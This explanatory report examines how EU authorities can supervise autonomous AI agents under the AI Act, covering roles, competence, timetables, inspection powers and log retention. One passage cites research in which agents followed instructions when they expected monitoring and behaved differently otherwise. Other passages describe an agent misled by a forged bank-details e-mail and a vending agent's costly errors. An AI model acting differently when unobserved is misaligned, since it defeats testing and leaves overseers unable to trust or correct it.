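# Can National Regulators Supervise Autonomous AI Agents?

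## What AI agents are and who supervises them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human input, using software tools such as a web browser, a code runner or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, write and release software, and run parts of their accounts. In the European Union, agents fall under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. National market surveillance authorities are responsible for much of its enforcement. These authorities grew out of product safety law and have more experience with toys and electrical goods than with software that acts by itself. Whether they can supervise agents became a practical question in 2026, when several agents caused incidents at organisations that had never agreed to deal with them.

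### An agent that pays the bills

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that sell agents, describes ordinary uses of agents such as invoice processing. The agent pulls the data from a PDF, checks them against the purchase order, sends the invoice for approval and triggers the payment.

Nannini and colleagues list five features that make a system an agent, and one that pays a company's supplier bills can have all of them. It plans, breaking the job of settling the month's bills into smaller tasks and choosing their order. It calls outside tools, in this case the accounting software, the company's e-mail and a bank's payment interface, which is the critical difference from a language model on its own. It carries out the steps in between without a person approving each one, though products vary a great deal in how often they pause for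 approval. It changes things outside itself by moving money out of an account. And it adapts, so if the bank rejects a payment, it may search the supplier's latest e-mails for a newer account number and try again.

That retry is risky because the latest e-mail may come from a fraudster. A conventional payment program would have stopped at the rejection, and a tester could have confirmed this beforehand by reading its rules. The agent's next step, however, depends on an e-mail that did not exist during testing.

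Agents are more likely to fail on longer jobs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, it will finish a fifty-step job without an error only about 60% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so this estimate is crude, but a good score on single steps is still a poor guide to performance on whole jobs.

An agent's surroundings matter as much as the number of steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the AI Act deals with agents, describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. Some months later Anthropic tried again with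 better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then went to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial and newer models have overtaken those of 2025, but an inspector who had watched the system in the first office would have learned rather little about how it would behave in the second. *Regulating AI Agents* also cites research that makes advance testing harder to rely on, in which agents followed instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise.

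An AI agent can also cause harm in several countries at once without having a seller or buyer in any of them. A faulty kettle reaches a second country by lorry, and an importer or distributor there has papers for it. An agent running in Belgium can pay the wrong accounts in Spain, Poland and Ireland in a single run of a few minutes, even if nobody in those three countries has ever sold, bought or heard of it.

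### Model, system, provider, deployer

The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of its help desk for the Act, that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions are enough to cover them, but it calls its thinking on the matter "only preliminary". The words "Agentic AI" entered the Act only in July 2026, through an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It added a list of codes that certification bodies use to state what kinds of AI they are competent to assess. Agentic AI appears there as an example under the code for emerging technologies that fit no other code.

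So the ordinary definitions have to cover agents, and two of them are easy to confuse. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many products; the models behind chatbots are the familiar example. An AI system, according to the legal text reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The invoice agent is an AI system, consisting of a model plus the instructions, bank and mailbox connections, and permissions that make the model useful to an accounts department.

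Under the Act, a provider is the person or company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether free or for money. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. Suppose an American developer trains the model, a Dutch software firm builds the invoice agent on it and sells it under its own brand, and a Belgian furniture maker runs it. The developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the furniture maker is the deployer. One company can hold several of these roles, and a company's role can also change. For example, a business that repurposes someone else's system in a way that makes it high-risk, a category explained below, legally becomes its provider.

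The arrangement is sensible in principle, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that no participant has a full view of the system. The model provider has the most technical knowledge but cannot foresee every risk that appears once someone connects the model to particular tools. The deployer knows the setting but has little insight into the model. The company that makes a tool the agent uses, such as a plug-in for reading bank statements, is often neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act affects it mainly through its contracts with others.

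### A law on the pattern of product safety

Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, RTR, points out that the EU legislator took many of these roles from product law, such as the rules on medical devices. The legislator also adopted product law's method of supervision. Under European product law, the legislator sets requirements, and the manufacturer checks its own product against them, usually using technical standards, and declares that it conforms before putting it on sale. National authorities later select some products, test them or review their documentation, and order changes where something is wrong.

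The AI Act works in much the same way. No regulator approves an AI system before it reaches the market. Providers judge how risky their system is, which duties follow and whether they have met them. Outside assessors are involved only in limited circumstances. The Act bans a few practices and attaches transparency duties to others, but most of its requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are systems used in one of eight listed areas, including hiring and credit scoring, or in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

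An agent that only pays invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk category, but it would fall inside if it also judged whether individual customers deserve credit. Classification therefore depends heavily on the purpose the provider states, which is awkward for agents that can do almost anything a clerk can do at a screen. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service, and a disclaimer alone is not enough.

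The Act is a product law, but an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act covers agents but fits them badly, because it treats risk as something a provider can determine at the moment of sale. Nannini and colleagues are more inclined to work with the law as it stands. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. If that reading holds, an authority could object to such an agent without first proving that it had harmed anyone. This would be a significant power, but only once the high-risk rules apply.

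### The three kinds of office

A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks AI systems on the market or in use and can order corrections, withdrawals and fines. Its basic powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. Any person or company can complain to it. Governments have wide freedom in choosing one, and their choices differ, according to a public register kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Cyprus gave the whole task to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies. Finland divided it among authorities that already supervised particular sectors, including energy and medicines.

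The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. Since the AI Omnibus, it also supervises many of the systems that model developers build on their own models.

The single point of contact exists because of arrangements like the Irish and Finnish ones. Each member state names one authority through which the AI Office and other states' authorities can reach it. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes the role as a central contact for both. A Spanish official with a question about a Finnish deployer, for example, writes to Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, which finds the Finnish body responsible for that sector.

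### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply at different times.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to designate their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers; transparency duties, for example for systems that talk to people; most remaining rules |
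| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed areas of use, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline. In March 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission's list had eight of the 27 required single points of contact. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and the separate authority that oversees certification bodies. Twelve had partly done so, and six had designated neither.

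The last two dates in the table are postponements. The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed them by sixteen months. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the original deadline. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement partly to missing technical standards and partly to states' delays in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

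In December 2026, an authority that receives a complaint about a hiring agent can act on a banned practice or a failure to tell the applicant that they are dealing with a machine. It cannot yet enforce the high-risk rules on record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy against the provider. Some agents will be exempt from those rules for longer. If a provider has lawfully placed a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Providers of agents change their products constantly, so whether the rules apply will often depend on what counts as significant.

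### Supervising duties and watching actions

Supervising an agent can mean checking that companies meet their legal duties, for example that the provider assessed the risks and wrote proper documentation and that the deployer followed the instructions. It can also mean watching what the agent does as it acts, such as each payment it makes, and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Act assigns the first task to authorities and leaves the second largely to companies. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and review experience from the use of their products and build them so that the deployer's staff can monitor, override and stop them.

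Where the AI Omnibus sets out how the AI Office may use the powers of a market surveillance authority, it provides for remote or on-site inspections, each with a stated subject and purpose. These seem to be individual inspections rather than live observation, although the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* more broadly includes "remote monitoring" among the authorities' powers.

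Gardhouse and colleagues regard this as a defect. Reports that were accurate when a company filed them may not cover the most consequential things an agent does later, so they would prefer authorities to monitor agents continuously while they are in use. They concede that new rules alone would not make this possible, because it also takes staff and technical infrastructure. Continuous monitoring would also reduce privacy, since an authority watching the invoice agent would see the company's suppliers, prices and bank details.

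Under current law, an authority will usually become involved in an incident after it has happened. The AI Act does not list what the authority must do then, but the powers and procedures in the Act amount to five tasks. An authority that fails at any of them will struggle to close the case.

1. Detect the incident. Word can come through reports that companies must file, through complaints and tips from outside, or through the authority's own inquiries. A supplier whose money went astray may complain to its customer without ever learning that an agent made the payment.
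2. Identify who is responsible. The fault may lie in the model, in the way the software firm connected it to the bank, in the permissions the furniture maker granted, or in a tool from a company outside the Act's categories.
3. Obtain the evidence. The most valuable item is the action log, the stored record of what the agent was told, what it did and which tools it called. Parts of it may sit with the deployer, the system provider and the model provider, in different countries.
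4. Order a correction. For a kettle that means a repair or a recall. The Act's definition of a recall extends to disabling an AI system, which suits agents, but the order has to arrive while it can still prevent something, and an agent that pays bills may run every night.
5. Coordinate with other authorities. The furniture maker is in Belgium, the software firm in the Netherlands and the unpaid suppliers in three other states, while the model provider answers to the AI Office in Brussels.

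## Which authority is responsible for which agent

In the invoice example, the Belgian authority would deal with the furniture maker, the Dutch authority with the software firm and the AI Office with the American model developer. If the American developer had also built the agent and sold it directly to the furniture maker, the Dutch authority would have no role. The AI Office would supervise the developer for both the model and the agent, even if the agent worked in the same way.

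### Article 75(1) and its exceptions

Article 75(1) of the AI Act, in the version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems, so national authorities cannot supervise the providers of those systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose AI model where the same provider, or providers in the same undertaking, developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. This competence took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

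"Undertaking" is a term from EU competition law, where it usually means an economic unit that may contain several companies. Without this word in the law, a model developer could move its agents into a subsidiary and so change its supervisor. Poland raised this worry in written comments collected in February 2026 by the Council, the body in which national governments negotiate EU laws. Czechia and Italy asked for a definition. The legislators kept the word without defining it, so people could still argue over whether a joint venture, or a start-up in which a model developer holds a large stake, belongs to the same undertaking as the developer.

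The exceptions apply only to systems that share a developer with their model. Among these, national authorities keep:

- systems related to products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the electricity supply
- systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide, in so far as they fall under Article 74(6), the rule on financial supervisors
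- systems for the administration of justice

The Commission had proposed only the exception for products. Cyprus, which chaired the negotiations between governments, added critical infrastructure in its first compromise text (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2026). Its third compromise text added exceptions for police, border, judicial and financial bodies (explanatory note in Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026).

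The exception for banks applies only if the bank has developed both the model and the system itself. If a model company sells banks its own credit-scoring agent, the AI Office supervises the company and the financial supervisor deals only with the bank. Germany had wanted the Council to exempt credit-scoring and insurance systems in the same way as regulated products, regardless of who built them. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so on a literal reading the exception for police forces has no effect. This is probably a drafting error, since the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains the exceptions by the existence of specific sectoral supervision.

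The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's undertaking. National authorities supervise all other deployers, even when the AI Office supervises the provider. An incident involving a model company's agent will therefore often have two supervisors, the AI Office for how the company built the agent and a national authority for how the customer used it.

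### Four agents

| Agent | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the user |
|---|---|---|
| A model company's own agent | AI Office | National authority, unless the user belongs to the company's group |
| A start-up's agent, built on another company's model and sold in three countries | National authorities in those countries | National authority |
| An open-source agent that a user runs at home | Usually nobody | Nobody |
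| A hiring agent that an employer uses | AI Office if the provider also developed the model, otherwise national authorities | National authority |

In the first row, the clearest case of AI Office responsibility, a company trains its own model and sells an agent that operates a web browser for its customers. The AI Act applies wherever the company is based, because Article 2(1) covers providers in third countries that sell into the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

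If the agent is high-risk, Article 75(1a) requires the company to report serious incidents to the AI Office, whereas other providers report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the authority of the state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If an American company has its representative in Dublin and its agent causes a serious incident in Kraków, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not itself oblige it to tell the Polish one. Portugal had asked the Council how the reports would fit with the work of national authorities when an incident affected one particular state, but the legislators did not really answer.

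The rule is also unclear for agents that use several models. Some products let the customer choose among models from rival developers, or pass parts of a job to a cheaper model from another developer. Article 75(1) is written for one model and one developer, so a model company's agent may or may not leave the AI Office's remit when a customer switches it to a competitor's model.

The start-up in the second row might be a Danish firm that builds a customer service agent on a large developer's model and sells it in Denmark, Germany and Italy. The agent and the model have different developers, so the AI Office supervises only the model. The GDPR gives one authority the lead in cross-border cases, but the AI Act has no equivalent. The Danish authority is best placed to approach the firm, since the firm's staff and documents are in Denmark. The German and Italian authorities can each open a case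 about what the firm sells in their countries.

Ordinary business events could bring this start-up under the AI Office's supervision. The model developer might buy it, or the start-up might train its own general-purpose model. The Netherlands told the Council that smaller organisations would find it increasingly easy to develop such models, and that the AI Office's exclusive remit would grow as a result. A very large online marketplace might also build the agent into its service. The AI Office would then supervise the start-up as the agent's provider, even though the marketplace and the start-up have different owners. It is unclear whether the AI Office would also supervise the copies the start-up sells elsewhere.

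Two rules leave almost nobody responsible for the open-source agent. Someone who downloads a free agent and connects it to her own mailbox is not a deployer, because the Act excludes private use. Article 2(12) also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone puts them on the market as high-risk systems or they fall under the bans or the transparency duties. If the agent sends abusive messages to strangers, the recipients can go to the police or a civil court, but probably not to a market surveillance authority.

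The transparency duties make this less certain. They cover systems intended to interact directly with people, and an agent that writes e-mails may be one. Its developers would then have duties as providers, and the responsible authority would again depend on whether they had also made the model. But a loose group of volunteers with no commercial activity may not be a provider. The user becomes a deployer if she runs the same agent for her translation business, and the national authority can then deal with her.

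The Act lists hiring as high-risk, so the fourth agent will face the heaviest duties once those apply. A French hospital that uses it to rank applicants is a deployer supervised by the French authority. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination cannot tell whether the hospital's settings or the provider's design is at fault, and she has no reason to know who trained the model. The French authority would have to work that out and, if the provider is a model company, leave the design question to the AI Office.

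The responsible authority changes again if the hospital ranks applicants with a general office agent that its provider never offered for hiring. The hospital may then legally become the provider of a high-risk system, as the previous section explained. That system and its model now have different developers, so supervision of the provider's duties passes from the AI Office to the French authority. Under Article 25(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the original provider must normally give the new one documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the French authority could be supervising a hospital that has almost no technical information about the system.

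### If the agent is not high-risk

Article 75(1) does not depend on an agent's risk class, so the division between the AI Office and national authorities is mostly the same for all classes, but there is less to supervise for an ordinary agent. Beyond the bans and the transparency duties, its provider has little more than a light duty to support staff in learning about AI, and it need not report serious incidents under the Act.

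In December 2026, this is true of every agent. In a presentation included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission told governments that no system counts as high-risk until the Act's classification rules apply. Until then, duties elsewhere in the Act that concern only high-risk systems, such as the duty to report incidents to the AI Office, have no practical effect.

In finance, an agent's risk class decides which authority is responsible for it, because Article 74(6) covers only high-risk systems. If a bank trains its own general-purpose model and builds two agents on it, the AI Office supervises the one that answers customers' questions, and from December 2027 the financial supervisor supervises the one that scores their credit. On a strict reading, the AI Office supervises both until then.

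### Asking the AI Office to act

A national authority can submit a request under Article 75(2a) if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement by a provider under the AI Office's exclusive competence. It sends the request through its country's single point of contact. The request has to name the provider or deployer, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and give the reasons for the suspicion. It also has to describe any harmful effects of the suspected infringement.

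The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it has to tell the single point of contact either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. An agent that pays bills every night would run about 120 times in that period. No deadline applies to any investigation that follows. If the AI Office does open a case, it must report major developments, which include a fine or a decision to withdraw the system from the market, according to the preamble to the European Union text.

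Article 75a(2) may give an authority an easier way to ask the AI Office to assess a matter. The authority needs only "reason to suspect" non-compliance, and its request does not have to include the listed contents. But the paragraph sets no deadline, so a cautious authority would probably prefer the more demanding route. People affected by an agent can complain directly to the AI Office without going through the national authority.

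If the AI Office refuses, the national authority does not regain competence over the case. The Netherlands had warned the Council that this would leave a gap in supervision. According to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the EU's data protection bodies raised a similar concern in a joint opinion, doubting that the proposal secured national authorities' ability to act where the AI Office had not acted or did not intend to. The request procedure partly addresses this concern by obliging the AI Office to give reasons within a fixed time.

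The AI Office also has some freedom not to open proceedings when it suspects non-compliance. The first compromise text required it to open them, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. The second compromise made this optional, and the adopted law kept that change. Austria objected that product law obliges authorities to correct non-compliance once they find it. The objection is fair, but any office with limited staff has to choose its cases.

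The national authority still has jurisdiction over the deployer. If a Belgian company uses a model company's agent carelessly, the Belgian authority can act against the Belgian company without asking anyone. The gap is therefore narrower than the Dutch warning suggests. It arises when the deployer has followed every instruction and the defect is in the agent.

National authorities must also assist the AI Office under Article 75(1b), for example during inspections on their territory. Under (1c), the relevant national authority assists whenever the AI Office needs access to a public body's data or AI system. Under (1d), the AI Office must notify the national authority before it bans or withdraws a system on that country's market. Sweden wanted national authorities to have the right to refuse requests that would seriously disrupt their own work, as they can under general market surveillance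 law, but Article 75 contains no such right.

### Dividing the cases inside a member state

National authorities supervise everything outside the AI Office's remit, and the AI Act partly determines how they divide this work. By default, the authority that already supervises a regulated product also supervises any high-risk AI in it, and the financial supervisor covers high-risk systems connected with regulated financial services. For high-risk systems in policing, migration, border control and the courts, a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Governments assign the rest as they like, which is how Ireland came to have 15 bodies.

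The AI Omnibus moved machinery out of this scheme and onto the list of products regulated almost entirely by sector law, and the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules. Machinery inspectors will therefore be responsible, under machinery law, for an agent that controls a factory press.

One agent can still fall under several authorities. In its comments to the Council, Austria gave the example of a biometric system that watches students for forbidden behaviour during tests. The system falls under the high-risk headings for biometrics and for education, it may trigger transparency duties, and it may even be a banned practice. A member state could have assigned each of these to a different authority. A single point of contact helps outsiders reach the right authority, but it does not decide which of the four acts first.

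Data protection authorities keep their GDPR powers whenever an agent handles personal data, whichever body is the market surveillance authority. For the French hospital, the labour or AI authority looks at the hiring agent, and the data protection authority looks at how it handles applicants' files. Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights have a weaker position under the AI Act. Under the amended Article 77, they obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The EU's data protection bodies supported such a central contact but wanted the market surveillance authority to act only as an administrative channel, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*.

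Germany adds a layer because its 16 federal states are responsible for much of its market surveillance and data protection. State offices inspect most products, and state commissioners supervise how private companies handle personal data. Under the German plan, the Bundesnetzagentur takes the cases that no existing authority covers and acts as the single point of contact, while BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, takes finance. The Bundesnetzagentur would then supervise a hiring agent at a Stuttgart company under the AI Act, and Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner would supervise it under the GDPR. If a clinic in the same city used a medical device containing a high-risk agent, the state authority that already inspects such devices would supervise the agent.

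Germany expected problems with information sharing. In its comments, it asked the Council to ensure that information flows efficiently between market surveillance authorities, national financial supervisors and the European Central Bank, and to examine to what extent market surveillance authorities must share the information they collect.

### The dispute over centralisation

When the final negotiations began, the law firm A&O Shearman noted that the Commission, Parliament and Council all accepted that the AI Office should supervise AI systems built on a model from the same provider. They disagreed about how far this supervision should extend. By then, governments had written 226 pages of comments on the first compromise text. In *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, Agence Europe interpreted the comments as a growing wish to regain control.

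The case for centralising rests mainly on expertise and coherence. The AI Office already supervises the models, and many failures of an agent begin in the model. An office that can examine both has less to reconstruct than a national authority that sees only the finished product. The preamble to the European Union text also cites the wide reach of these systems and the Commission's existing supervision of the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. A company would also deal with one authority where it might otherwise deal with 27. In the Council of the EU paper, the Commission argued that the central route would cost less too, with 53 additional posts against an estimated 117 across the member states. Some sceptics accepted part of this case, including Germany, which wanted the AI Office to oversee systems from the developers of the most powerful models, except in regulated products,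 and conceded that this could relieve its own authorities.

The opponents had different complaints and did not all want the same thing. In the comments to the Council, the Netherlands argued that the AI Office would sometimes lack knowledge of the field in which a system worked, and that its inspectors could end up on the premises of national courts or police forces. Estonia doubted that exclusive competence respected the principle that the EU should act only where states cannot, and proposed limiting it to cross-border cases. Poland feared that if a few companies came to dominate the model market, most AI supervision would in effect move to Brussels. Slovakia asked that national authorities be able to raise concerns on their own initiative, which the request procedure now allows.

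Austria objected that national market surveillance authorities have to meet legal standards of independence, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, a political body. The Commission had argued two months earlier, in the December 2025 presentation in the Council of the EU paper, that the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the same independence requirements do not apply. This may be the correct reading of the law, but it does not remove Austria's concern. Spain made a related point about Article 75(1e), which makes the AI Office responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems before sale as well as supervising them afterwards. Under the adopted version, the Commission must hand the assessments to certification bodies, which removes most of the conflict between the two roles.

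Ireland asked the Council to wait until there had been time to judge whether the division of powers under the Digital Services Act worked. Irish authorities had more to lose than most, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The advice was still sensible, but the legislators did not take it.

Germany's objection is the hardest to answer for agents. Germany argued that responsibility would depend on who developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. Two employers in the same town could use hiring agents that make the same mistake, yet the AI Office would supervise one agent's provider and a national authority the other's, because only one provider had trained its own model. This makes sense if the mistake came from the model. If it came from the way someone connected the agent to a database of applicants, the AI Office's knowledge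 of models would help little, and the national authority, which may know local employers well, could act only against the employer.

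## What the law lets an authority demand

A national authority that takes up an agent case gets most of its powers from a list that EU legislators wrote in 2019 for products in general. Article 14(4) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires every member state to give its market surveillance authorities at least the eleven powers it lists. Paragraph 1 of the European Union's *Article 74*, part of the AI Act, extends the list to AI by making "product" cover every AI system within the Act's scope and "economic operator" cover deployers as well as providers. An inspector can therefore use all the listed powers on the invoice agent, although it is not high-risk, and against the furniture maker as well as the software firm.

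The AI Act adds powers and duties, but most of them apply only to high-risk systems. On the Commission's reading, described in the previous section, no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, authorities must rely on the other powers and duties.

| Power or duty | Systems covered | Usable in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, inspections, samples, corrective orders (Article 14(4)) | All AI systems | Yes |
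| Remote inspection and sampling (Article 74(5)) | All AI systems | Yes |
| Training and test datasets (Article 74(12)) | High-risk only | No |
| Source code (Article 74(13)) | High-risk only | No |
| Model information through the AI Office (Article 75(3)) | High-risk only | No |
| Companies' duty to keep logs (Articles 19 and 26) | High-risk only | No |
| Companies' duty to report serious incidents (Article 73) | High-risk only | No |

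### The general list

The power to demand documents will probably matter most in an agent case. An authority can require a company to hand over documents, technical specifications and data about the product, in any format and wherever the company stores them. If the Dutch software firm keeps the agent's action log on a server in Virginia, the Dutch authority can still order the firm to produce it and can take a copy. The authority can also ask about the supply chain, which for an agent would presumably include the underlying model, the companies behind its tools and the number of customers who run it. It can demand information about who owns a website too, which could help when somebody sells an agent from a site with no name on it.

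An authority can make these demands only of economic operators. The bank, the e-mail host and the maker of the plug-in that reads bank statements will usually not be operators of the agent under the AI Act, so the authority cannot use Article 14(4) to obtain their records of what the agent did. It can still accept whatever they volunteer, because Article 14(5) lets it use any information as evidence. The same applies to the unpaid suppliers in Spain, Poland and Ireland.

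Inspectors can enter unannounced any premises that the company uses for its business. They can also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, for example by buying a toaster in a shop and opening it in a laboratory. To test an agent, an inspector could open an account in the name of an invented furniture company, connect a mailbox full of invoices, and see whether the agent acts on a forged change of bank details. Such a test is cheap and the provider cannot prepare for it. But the agent's behaviour depends on what is in the mailbox, so passing the test would prove little about what happened in Belgium.

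The power over online interfaces comes closest to letting an authority shut an agent down. If an authority has no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk, it can require the company to remove content about the product from a website or app, or to warn users. If the company ignores this, the authority can require online intermediaries to restrict access to the site. The procedure suits a web shop that sells dangerous chargers, and it would also work on an agent that customers run through the provider's website. It would do little about an agent installed on a customer's own servers.

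An authority needs a legal ground to order a product corrected or withdrawn, and these grounds are the part of the 2019 regulation that fits agents worst. Under Article 16, an authority acts when a product is liable to compromise its users' health or safety, or when it does not conform to EU product law. The invoice agent harmed suppliers rather than users, and their losses were financial. Article 79 of the AI Act, a separate procedure for AI systems that present a risk, also covers risks to fundamental rights, but that would help a rejected job applicant more than an unpaid supplier. The authority would therefore have to show that the invoice agent breaks a rule, and in December 2026 very few rules apply to it.

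Before issuing an order, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard. An agent that runs every night would run about fourteen times in that period. If the matter is urgent on grounds of health, safety or another public interest that the relevant law protects, the authority can issue the order first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible. It is unclear whether misdirected payments are urgent in this sense.

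Member states may also choose whether their authorities exercise each power directly, through another public body, or only after applying to a court. An inspector may therefore need a judge's approval in one country for a step that requires none in another.

### Remote inspection, datasets and source code

Article 74(5) of the AI Act allows authorities to use two of the eleven powers remotely, namely unannounced inspections and sampling. This is sensible for software that runs in a data centre abroad. The article does not specify practical details, such as whether the company must create a login for the inspector or how long the inspector may stay connected.

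For high-risk systems, Article 74(12) also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authority needs them. The provider may have to grant this access through a programming interface or another remote tool. For the French hospital's hiring agent, the test data could show whether the provider ever checked how the agent ranks applicants with foreign names. The provider may be unable to supply the underlying model's training data, because a firm that builds on someone else's model does not normally have them.

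Under Article 74(13), an authority can demand source code only as a last resort. It must make a reasoned request, it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it must have already exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

These conditions probably hinder investigations of agents less than they seem to. A typical agent's code is a fairly thin layer that passes instructions to a model and carries out the tool calls the model returns. The choice to search the mailbox for a newer account number comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and nobody can find that choice by reading the weights as a programmer reads code. The agent's written instructions and permission settings would be more informative, and an authority can probably obtain those as ordinary documents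 or data under the 2019 list.

The conditions apply only to high-risk systems. For all other products, Article 14(4) allows access to embedded software where an authority needs it to assess compliance, and does not require other tests first. Read literally, the rules would let an inspector examine the code of a lightly regulated chatbot more easily than that of a hiring agent. A court would probably avoid this result by applying the principle of proportionality, which the 2019 regulation requires for every use of these powers.

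### The evidence that companies must keep

An authority can demand only records that exist, so its access to information depends largely on what the Act makes companies record. Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation and, under Article 18, keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 12 also requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.

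The law requires logs to be kept for a much shorter time than documentation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

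The six-month retention period for logs can easily end before an authority knows what to ask for. Suppose the hospital's agent rejects an applicant on 10 January. She hears in March that she did not get the job, learns in May from a former colleague that software ranked the applicants, and complains in June. If the French authority asks the hospital for the log in mid-July, the hospital may lawfully have deleted it a few days earlier.

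The law sets no minimum for the invoice agent's logs, because the log duties cover only high-risk systems. The software firm may keep logs for its own purposes, and accounting law will make the furniture maker keep payment records for years, though these show only where the money went and not why the agent sent it there.

Even where the duty to keep logs applies, the Act is vague about what they must contain. Logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. Article 12 prescribes particular entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It does not mention tool calls, the instructions an agent received or the model version it ran on. Since each company keeps only the logs under its own control, no single company has to hold the complete record.

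The AI Omnibus kept the retention periods but reduced some of the paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps, may now submit their technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission will design. Many agent developers are this size. The Omnibus also shortened the register entry for a system that falls in a listed area but that its provider considers harmless enough not to be high-risk. The entry no longer has to summarise the provider's reasons or list the member states where the system is available. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider must still document its assessment, and authorities should be able to request it. But an authority must now ask the provider where an agent registered this way is available.

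### When the missing information concerns the model

The Dutch software firm can tell an inspector what its agent sent to the American model and what came back, but little about the model itself. Under Article 75(3) of the European Union's AI Act, a national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

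This procedure is useful but applies only in limited cases. The AI Office judges which information is relevant, and the authority cannot check that judgement because it has not seen the rest of the material. The phrase "information related to the general-purpose AI model" fits test results and known failure modes well. It less clearly covers the developer's records of the calls that one customer's agent made on a particular night, which someone investigating an agent would want more. The invoice agent will not qualify for the procedure even after December 2027. The Dutch authority could still ask the AI Office for help, but Article 75 would not oblige the AI Office to answer within a fixed time, or at all.

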